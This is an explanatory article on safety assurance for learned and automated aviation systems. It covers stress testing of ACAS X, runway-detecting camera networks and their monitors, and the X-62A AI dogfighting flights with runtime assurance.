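The distance penalty leads the search toward closer and closer misses. Once it has found near-collisions, the bonus is the same for all of them, so only the probabilities matter. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A near-collision that requires two maneuvers with a probability of 0.01 each scores 2 × ln 0.01 = −9.2, and one that requires a single maneuver with a probability of 0.001 scores ln 0.001 = −6.9. The second scores higher and is indeed ten times as likely. (Turn and climb rates vary continuously, so the real program uses probability densities. These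 rank the encounters but are not the chance of anything happening.)

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save an encounter halfway through and return to it. Lee and colleagues got around this with seeds, which are numbers used to start a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same draws. For each simulated second, the search picks a seed, and the encounter model turns it into a maneuver. To get back to second 20, the search restarts the encounter and replays the first 20 seeds.

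A method called Monte Carlo tree search decides which seeds to try. It builds a tree in which every branch is a seed and every path is the beginning of an encounter. On each pass, the program starts at second zero and keeps taking the branch with the highest value of

average score + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of visits to the current point, *n* is the number of times it has taken this branch, and *c* sets how much it explores. The second term is large for branches it has rarely tried. The program also adds new seeds at points it visits often, about 25 of them by the hundredth visit. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. After 2,000 passes, it returns the encounter with the highest score.

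### What the search found in ACAS X

ACAS X's table comes from optimization rather than training data, so ACAS X is not a learned component. But the search works the same way on a neural network, because it only requires running the software, not inspecting its internals. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners.

Starting from 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found a near-collision in 18. Ordinary random simulation found none when given the same computing time. Lee and colleagues grouped the cases by hand, although most had more than one cause:

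- **Crossing during the delay.** In one encounter, ACAS X told an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The pilot then began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advisory too late.
- **High turn and vertical rates.** One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other was descending steeply.
- **Maneuvers against the advisory.** The pilot flew hard in the wrong direction during the five-second delay and only then obeyed.
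- **Sudden maneuvers.** Two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes, and one accelerated toward the other just as they were about to pass.

Lee and colleagues considered such cases very rare in practice. They thought the sudden maneuvers were even rarer than the model implied, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before issuing an advisory, and the simulator omitted those warnings.

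The search also covered 100 encounters with three aircraft placed at equal angles on a circle and flying toward its center, and it found near-collisions in 25. The most important ones came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, which supports the method because the search found a real flaw without being directed to it.

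Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, its rule-based predecessor, by running two simulators in parallel on the same seeds. They rewarded a near-collision in one and penalized it in the other. They started from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best results from each.

| Near-collision with | Avoided by | Cases found | Starting encounters that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
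| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The last column is probably the better comparison, because ten results from one start may be nearly the same encounter. A split as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen by chance about one time in 20, so this is weak evidence that ACAS X is safer. Ordinary simulation gives much stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues cite 75 million simulated encounters in which ACAS X had 17% fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

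The search is more useful for showing how each system fails, which an average over 75 million encounters would not reveal. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one case, two aircraft approaching each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second could not level off in time. TCAS tended to fail by reversing its advice as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and in one case they crossed three times before the near-collision. The results went to the FAA's development team and became part of the certification case for ACAS X.

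### Searches on learned components

Katz and colleagues list later uses of adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems. Researchers have also developed related searches tailored to particular learned components in aircraft.

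A camera system that detects runways can fail on a single image, so there is no sequence of events to search. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested such a neural network by varying the distance to the runway and the angle of the approach. A simulator drew the runway for each combination, and the network either detected it or missed it. Each test was slow, so they fitted a *surrogate model*, a fast substitute for a slower simulation, to predict where the network would fail. Their program picked new test points where the surrogate was uncertain, along the predicted border between success and failure, and inside the predicted failure region. It then ran importance sampling on the surrogate, which took almost no computation. Xwing, where two of the researchers worked, was using the method to supplement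 the FAA certification of the machine-learning components in an autonomous cargo aircraft.

Drones have monitors that reject implausible sensor data. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) searches for disturbances that pass the monitor's statistical checks and still seriously degrade the mission. Earlier searches did not require disturbances to pass these checks. The requirement seems a clear improvement, because it excludes failures that the rest of the aircraft would have prevented.

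Some learned systems that could benefit from such a search have not had one. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) trained a policy to keep small drones apart and still saw rare collisions. Its only explanation is a hypothesis that in dense traffic one drone's maneuver confuses or delays the others. A stress test would show the most likely collisions step by step, so engineers could check whether they fit this hypothesis.

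### From likely failures to a failure rate

Because the search steered toward failure, the 18 near-collisions in 100 searches do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that the search may have missed near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, so those can't be assumed safe.

The most likely failure can also account for only a small part of the total risk. Suppose one sequence of maneuvers leads to a collision with a probability of one in 100 million, and each of 10,000 slightly different sequences of another kind does so with a probability of one in ten billion. The search returns the single sequence, but the others together are 100 times as likely.

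Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues measured how narrow the search can be. They simulated a rule-based system that automatically keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, and collected 1,000 crashes by random simulation. For each method they tested, they then measured the share of these crashes that were similar to at least one the method had generated. The share was 0.2% for adaptive stress testing and 98% for a diffusion model, a type of network often used to generate images. The F-16 crashes all seemed to be of one general kind, so adaptive stress testing had not missed a different kind, but it had explored only a tiny part of this one. The ACAS X study partly avoided this weakness by starting from many different encounters.

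The better reply is to estimate the failure probability directly, using importance sampling with a computer learning how to rig the simulator. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a network that looks at the current situation and decides how to shift the odds for the next time step. In an aircraft encounter, it learned to steer the intruder toward the other aircraft from above and from below. They compared it with other methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which fails about once in 45,000 simulated encounters, and on the F-16 system, which fails about once in 15,000. Each method had 50,000 runs. The table shows the average error of the estimated failure probability:

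| Method | Collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random simulation | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method (same shift in every situation) | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier method based on reinforcement learning | 91% | 94% |
| New method | 18% | 9% |

On collision avoidance, the earlier reinforcement-learning method estimated the risk at about a tenth of its true value. The sudden-climb example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is also a second way to collide, without any climb, with a probability of three in a million, so the true total is four in a million. Only 10,000 of the rigged simulator's runs have no climb, so there is a 97% chance that none of them produces this kind of collision. The estimate is then one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In the remaining 3% of cases, there is usually one such collision, which has a weight of about 2 and raises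 the estimate to roughly 100 in a million. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimates would match the true risk, but an individual estimate is almost always wrong.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer could check their estimates against ten million ordinary runs because the failures were fairly common. The same check for a failure rate of one in a billion would take 100 billion runs. Newer methods have this problem too. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate to choose where to sample, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explores regions that ordinary sampling would rarely reach.

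### The simulator and the real sky

All of these estimates are probabilities inside a simulator. In the example, the estimate of one in a million depends on sudden climbs happening once in 10,000 encounters. If real pilots make them once in 1,000, the true rate is ten times higher, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

A search also cannot find failures that its simulator rules out. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect compliance, so their simulated pilots always followed an advisory eventually. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instructions contradicted TCAS. The stress test could not have produced that accident. It also modeled sensors without noise, so it could not have found a failure caused by a bad bearing measurement. Adding the missing behavior to the simulator can close both gaps, but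 someone has to think of that behavior and estimate how common it is.

Flight tests check the simulator. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools. The aircraft had to stay safely apart, so these flights could not reproduce the near-collisions that matter most. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months. These flights revealed that the traffic alerts and tracking software still needed changes after years of simulation.

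Regulators and researchers continue to look for problems in service by collecting the messages that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they issue an advisory. TCAS records helped the ACAS X developers eliminate many unwanted alerts. New types of aircraft, such as air taxis, have no comparable history, and Katz and colleagues note that encounter models for them have to rely on expert judgment.

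## Runway cameras: accuracy that depends on light and place

A control system that steers an aircraft down the middle of a runway needs the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the direction it is pointing. A neural network can estimate both from a camera image, but it is harder to test than a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, because even a small image has thousands of pixels, each of which is an input. Engineers therefore rely mainly on tests in different light and at different airports to learn where the network works.

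Boeing's TaxiNet, a well-known network of this kind, uses a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centerline and its heading error. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required it to track the centerline to within 1.5 meters at all times. Researchers have since built many similar networks, and GE engineers used some of them in a study that the FAA published in July 2026.

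*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centerline after touchdown. It might serve as a backup when the pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. Wrong steering after touchdown could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assign the system design assurance level A.

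### Five networks and one runway

The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A simulated Cessna moves along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. The researchers who built the networks wanted to analyze them with a proof tool, so they kept them small by shrinking the pictures:

1. They cropped out the sky and the airplane's nose.
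2. They converted the rest to a gray image of 128 by 256 pixels.
3. They divided it into 128 squares and replaced each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which left an image of 8 by 16 pixels.
4. They shifted the brightness so that every image had the same average.

They trained four networks, each on about 45,000 images from a single condition (morning, afternoon, overcast or night), and a fifth on all 179,327 images. They then tested all five on about 6,600 separate images from each condition.

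The results are losses, calculated as the squared error in offset plus the squared error in heading, averaged over all images. With offset in meters and heading in degrees, an image whose estimates are off by one meter and one degree has a loss of 2.

| Trained on | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
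| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon network works about as well under clouds as in the afternoon, but at night its loss is 21 times higher, at 68.9. The square root of that is 8.3, so if most of the error is in the offset, the network is typically off by about eight meters. Training on all conditions reduces the night loss to 15.7, which still corresponds to about four meters. The night network does worse on night images than the network trained on all conditions, with a loss of 21.6, so night images seem to be hard in themselves, perhaps because little of the runway remains visible after the images are shrunk.

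### What the average hides

The all-conditions network has an average loss of 6.4 over all 26,396 test images. This is twice its typical daytime loss and less than half its night loss, so the average is not a good measure of its performance in either condition. Night images make up a quarter of the test set but account for 62% of the total loss. Assuming instead that one landing in ten takes place at night would lower the average to 4.5 without any improvement in the network's night performance.

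Even the figures for a single condition are averages, so they can hide rare failures. A network that is off by 50 meters in one image out of 1,000 and perfect in the rest has a loss of 2.5, which is lower than the all-conditions network's loss in any light.

The table also covers only one runway, so it doesn't measure how the networks would do on another. A network that scores well here may have learned this runway's width, markings and surroundings. Real conditions also add dirt, glare and vibration at the camera, and snow and worn paint on the runway. GE's design has cameras on the nose and both wings, but the images show only the view from the right wing. Each camera views the runway from a different angle, so the same network would probably misjudge the aircraft's offset from the centerline if it used images from the other two.

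### From a wrong estimate to a wrong path

The losses are open-loop results, so they do not show where the aircraft would end up. *SAVER* (2024) uses a simple controller for the same simulated aircraft and runway, which calculates the steering angle *φ* from the estimated offset *p* and heading error *θ*:

*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*.

If the network always places the aircraft four meters too far to the right, the controller steers left until the estimated offset is zero, and the aircraft then rolls four meters left of the centerline. If the error instead alternates between four meters right and four meters left from one image to the next, the corrections largely cancel out. The offset errors add 16 to the loss in both cases.

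In the closed-loop test in *SAVER*, the aircraft started five meters off the centerline, pointing ten degrees away from it, and random noise disturbed every pixel. The controller had to bring the aircraft within one meter of the centerline after 100 meters of taxiing, but it could not reach a 90% probability of doing so.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the probability that TaxiNet eventually steers an aircraft off the taxiway. It sorts the possible positions into a few classes and estimates how often the network mistakes one class for another. Those error rates come from a particular set of images, so a result based on daytime images would not hold at night.

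A proof would have to cover every image the camera might take. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a second network that generates runway images, then checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway and moves toward its center. The proof covers only images the second network can generate, so it is limited in the same way as a simulator.

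### The safety argument

In GE's design, each of the three cameras has its own network and an input filter that blocks images unlike the training data. A flight management system compares the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The hazard analysis starts with the whole system, which can fail by not steering or by steering wrongly. The engineers rate both as catastrophic. They then ask how the camera units could cause each failure, and again rate both missing data and misleading data as catastrophic. At the level of the network, they give two examples:

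- A *robustness failure* occurs when noise, tilt or stretching in an image leads to a wrong estimate. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, found that a network studied with Airbus was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.
- An *out-of-distribution failure* occurs when the images change, for example after a camera is replaced, and the filter blocks them, so the network produces no estimate.

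The filter prevents wrong steering, which would be catastrophic, by withholding data. But if all three filters withhold data, nothing steers the aircraft, which is also catastrophic.

To connect this analysis to evidence, Paul and colleagues use the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. A product must have three properties:

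- *Intent*: the stated requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- *Correctness*: the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Intent is close to validation, and correctness is close to verification. For each property, the engineers list premises that need supporting evidence. For example, the training data must fit the operating conditions, and the data used to qualify the network must be separate from the data used to develop it.

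Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. The engineers therefore require a list of every way the component could contribute to an accident, with a remedy for each, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. They admit that proving the list complete is hard.

The example does not yet meet its own standard for intent. Its requirements include computing the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but they omit the offset and don't specify how accurate either estimate must be. Another requirement calls for training data that covers "all known" harmless variations that can affect the output, which would be very difficult to check. The engineers call this requirement notional and leave its quality out of scope. Their account of what someone would have to show is useful, and the table of losses suggests that this network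 would not pass for night landings.

### Do three networks fail independently?

The engineers use three cameras because a single network cannot detect errors in its own estimate. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule will not catch two or three networks making the same mistake, because their estimates agree.

Three networks trained alike will often make the same mistake, and using different training images does not prevent this. GE's table shows that the morning, afternoon and overcast networks, which were each trained on different images, all fail at night.

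Suppose each of three networks badly misjudges the offset in one daytime landing out of 1,000 and one night landing out of five, and one landing in 20 takes place at night. Each network then fails in about 1.1% of all landings. If the failures were independent, two or more networks would fail together about once in 2,800 landings. But all three are unreliable at night, so at least two fail together in about 10% of night landings, or about once in 190 landings overall. Even this figure assumes that the networks fail independently of one another on any given night, which is optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in ordinary software.

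Using three cameras protects against a cracked lens or dirt on one of them, and perhaps against glare that reaches only one. Combining components of different designs should protect better. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, suggest dissimilar redundant components for a network that reads airport signs, so that each component could meet a lower assurance level. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) covers the same network and aims for level C, partly through the system's architecture. A satellite receiver or a radio beam seems better to pair with a camera than another network trained on the same pictures, because neither depends on light.

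### How often may a network miss?

Independence between successive images also matters. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) uses a safety target to work out how often a network may fail on a single image. The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a no-entry sign. Pilots also watch for these signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure, and the safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign once in 5,000 taxi operations.

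The detector gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches the sign. It confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

*P* = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. When *p* is 0.124, *P* is one in 5,000, exactly the limit. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives about one failure in 20,000. A network that is wrong about every tenth image could therefore be good enough for this job.

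This formula depends heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next, and in successive images they are not. In the extreme case, the network misses a given sign either in all 12 images or in none. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then means that the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai recognizes the problem and uses the formula only to set the requirement. To verify it, engineers have to test on realistic sequences of images. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes 15,000 taxi operations toward a sign without a missed warning.

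### Other simulators and other runways

Researchers need pictures of many runways to study how networks perform in new places. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents an open dataset of runways seen during approach. Most of the images are synthetic, made from Google Earth, and the rest are hand-labeled frames from real landings, taken from YouTube channels (*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, 2024). The task is to find the runway in the image, which is the first step toward calculating the aircraft's position.

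*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset's synthetic part to about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, drawn from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. It used half the airports for training and half for testing, so no network could score well by memorizing a runway. A network trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. The network trained on all five did best overall. GE's images come only from X-Plane, so this result is a reason to doubt that GE's losses would hold outside the simulator, although estimating an offset is a different task from finding a runway.

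Another test covered the edge of the ODD, which here is mainly a cone of permitted approach positions and angles. A network trained only on runways inside the limits found 57% of the runways just outside them. A second network, also trained on examples just outside the limits, found 95%. Training data that reaches beyond the ODD therefore makes a sudden failure at its edge less likely. But all the images show clear weather, because some of the image sources cannot produce anything else.

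Durand and colleagues instead trained their detector on every runway where it would be used. They separated the training and test data only by landing, so images from one landing never appeared in both. This is sensible for a cargo airline with a fixed list of airports, but it makes the list part of the ODD, and someone has to update it when an airport repaints or rebuilds a runway.

Real images are still scarce in such studies. Dmitriev and colleagues used 500 synthetic images of airport signs and about 50 real ones, and reported an average precision above 99% on the combined test set. Even with no mistakes on the 50 real images, the network's error rate on such images could be as high as 6% by the 3/*n* rule.

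### Eighteen approaches in Florida

In March 2021 the Swiss company Daedalean demonstrated a camera-based landing system to FAA staff in Florida. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes two flights with 18 approaches in a small Cessna. The evaluation covered guidance from about two nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. The training data included some of the runways but not two parallel ones at Vero Beach.

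The system worked well on most approaches. On one of the two unfamiliar runways, it worked despite severe sun glare and sharp turns. On the other, it worked on two of four approaches. In the other two, the parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the correct one. Its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance, which is much better than guiding the pilot to the wrong runway. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway.

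As the light faded, the system detected the runway later and later, and on the final landing it failed to detect it at all. The FAA pilots noted that in the evening they could still see the runway when the system could not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure, so its pictures were darker than what the pilots saw. The final landing was outside the stated operating limits, which require the sun to be at least five degrees above the horizon. The limit therefore rightly excludes these conditions, but a pilot who can see the runway clearly may not expect the system to fail.

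Another error came from the recorded runway width rather than the networks. In an image from a single camera, a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one farther away, so the system looks up the runway's width in a database. If the listed width is 5% too small, the estimated distance is also 5% too small. On one landing approach, the listed width was slightly wrong, and the system underestimated both distance and altitude.

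Eighteen approaches are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all had gone perfectly, they would have supported only the claim that the rate is at most about 15%. The flights also could not have verified a requirement like Boeing's 1.5 meters, because the GPS data used for comparison had an assumed uncertainty of ten meters. Warwick reports in *Daedalean Sets Up In U.S. As AI Avionics Move Toward Certification* that Daedalean and its partner Avidyne went on to seek certification for a landing guidance and traffic detection system.

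### Monitors that reject unfamiliar images

Daedalean's design includes a detector for unfamiliar images, but it was unfinished, so the company switched it off for the Florida flights. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such monitors work on the original LARD data. They trained a small runway detector and combined it with three kinds of monitor:

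- An *ODD monitor* uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach cone.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* measures the brightness, color saturation, edges and randomness of an image, and rejects it if any of these would be extreme among the training images.
- A *model-scope monitor* looks at values inside the network and rejects the result if they differ from those seen in correct detections.

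The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The researchers left out LARD's real images, because the detector had learned only from synthetic ones. By their strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted results |
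|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch nearly half of the errors, but they also reject images that the detector handled correctly, and these make up 31.1% of all images. Of the results they accept, 17.7% are wrong, compared with 20.2% with no monitor or with one that rejects images at random. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors barely improve on random rejection. Some of the false alarms are justified, since a system should not operate outside its ODD even if it happens to be right. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

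They also degraded the images artificially. A medium level of one kind of blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, but the out-of-distribution monitor still rejected 19% of the images, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties it measures. With even slight random noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of the images. This caught every error, but the detector had been correct on two-thirds of the rejected images.

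These figures are for single images, and a system can tolerate a few rejected images during a landing. But noise or darkness can last for the whole landing and affect all three cameras. If GE's input filters responded like this monitor, they would cut off the steering data, and the hazard analysis rates that loss as catastrophic too. Rejecting an image makes a landing safer only if something else can steer, such as a pilot or a simple backup controller that does not need the camera.

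## The X-62A: flying learned pilots in a real fighter aircraft

In December 2022 the US military began letting learned components fly a real fighter, the X-62A. It is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. To guard against bad decisions by the software, a safety pilot could switch it off, and an automatic system disconnected it when the aircraft approached a limit.

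### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019 to develop combat software that pilots can trust. DARPA started with dogfights (air combat within visual range) because human pilots also have to master them before more complicated missions. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, software from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

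The agents learned through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries maneuvers in a simulator, receives points for good results, and adjusts its weights to make the maneuvers that earned points more likely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that learned several styles of flying for different parts of a fight and switched between them. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one of the ACE contractors says it ran millions of simulated dogfights per day, in a league where the best agents faced ever stronger opponents.

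An agent learns to avoid only the dangers it loses points for. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the early agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. Some of those victories may therefore have depended on maneuvers that would have damaged a real F-16. The ACE team added structural limits before any agent flew a real aircraft.

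Shield AI tested its agents in simulation, then connected them to real aircraft hardware, and then flew them. It expected an agent to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive, and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The safety rules were limits that a computer can check. The aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft, or the crews would stop the exercise.

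The first flights were against simulated opponents. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, which ACE shared with a program for longer-range combat. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to offensive ones, and finally the two aircraft flew at each other nose to nose.

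Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the official figures:

- The team made 21 test flights.
- It changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.
- The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.
- The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision at their closest point.

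The sources disagree about whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) includes them, giving 21 as the total for December 2022 through September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the 21 flights before the dogfights. Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, they said the agents had broken none of the training rules. The official announcements do not include the number of times the automatic system disconnected an agent, so the unused switch does not show that the agents stayed well clear of every limit.

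### Retraining between flights

After the first flights, DARPA's program manager reported "some differences" from how the agents had flown in simulation, but no major issues. The commandant of the Test Pilot School told Defense One that some of the agents' behavior was unexpected.

Shield AI gives the clearest example. Test pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, which made the engagements difficult in real flight. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the opponent. Engineers added this constraint to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Aircraft engineers would call this a failure of validation, because the agent was doing what its training rewarded, but the training had left out something fighter pilots knew.

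Engineers could make such corrections quickly. They retrained the agents daily, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They could also load changes while the aircraft was waiting to take off, and switch between versions of an agent in the air.

Retraining is a good way to improve an agent, but it also makes the safety of any one agent harder to show. It changes the agent's weights, so flights made beforehand are only indirect evidence of how the retrained agent will behave. Even if a single agent had made all 21 flights without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 13% per flight. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that an agent causes a collision in at most one flight in 10,000 would take 30,000 flights without a collision, or about 1,200 years at the pace of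 the ACE campaign.

Shield AI's co-founder told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements. Showing this would take about 3,000 fights without a loss, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation.

Twenty-one flights can show that the software and the aircraft work together, that the agents can fly within the rules in the situations tested, and where the simulator is wrong. Finding the simulator's errors is probably the most valuable of these, because almost all the evidence about an agent's performance comes from the simulator.

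In April 2024 the school's commandant said there was no civil or military pathway to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. The Pentagon has policies for testing AI-enabled systems, but a test policy alone does not establish what evidence would be enough for certification.

### How runtime assurance works

The ACE team could change its agents so often because the aircraft's safety did not depend on them alone. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's automatic safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft gets close to any of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The 2022 upgrades left this core system unchanged. AFRL credits the system's design with letting engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours.

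This is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler, trusted monitor takes over from a learned component when the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit. The first edition of the standard for it, ASTM F3269, appeared in 2017 and covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing beforehand that each component is reliable enough. It applies to any "complex function" that developers cannot assure in the usual way, including machine learning, and one appendix gives a machine-learning autopilot as a worked example.

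The method has four parts:

1. **The limit.** Engineers write the safety rule as a number that the monitor can calculate from trusted sensors, such as height above a floor.
2. **The prediction.** The monitor repeatedly calculates what would happen if the backup took over now.
3. **The switch.** When the backup would only just keep the aircraft within the limit, the monitor disconnects the learned component.
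4. **The backup controller.** Conventional software flies a simple recovery, such as leveling the wings and pulling up.

Suppose the floor is 10,000 feet and the aircraft is descending at *v* feet per second. The monitor and the backup need *d* seconds to react and level the wings, during which the descent continues at full speed. The backup then pulls up and slows the descent steadily to zero over a recovery time of *T* seconds. The average speed during the pull-up is half of *v*, so the aircraft loses

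*vd* + *vT*/2

feet in total. Let *d* be one second, and let the pull-up slow the descent by 100 feet per second every second, which takes a pull of about 4 g (four times the force of gravity).

| Descent rate (feet per second) | Recovery time (seconds) | Height lost (feet) | Monitor must switch by (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 150 | 10,150 |
| 300 | 3 | 750 | 10,750 |
| 500 | 5 | 1,750 | 11,750 |

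The last row corresponds to a 30-degree dive at about 600 knots. A monitor that switched at 10,000 feet regardless of descent rate would let the aircraft sink to 8,250 feet in this dive. One that always switched at 11,750 feet would be safe at all three rates but would interrupt gentle descents unnecessarily. The monitor therefore has to predict the recovery accurately. If the pull-up from the steep dive takes six seconds instead of five, the aircraft loses 2,000 feet and ends up 250 feet below the floor.

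The F-16 already has a system of this kind for human pilots. Hitting the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, partly because hard turns can disorient pilots or knock them unconscious. The *automatic ground-collision avoidance system* compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system has saved lives. The ASTM standard uses a ground-collision system as its first worked example. The F-16's system is a strong precedent for the method, although stationary ground is easier to avoid than another fighter.

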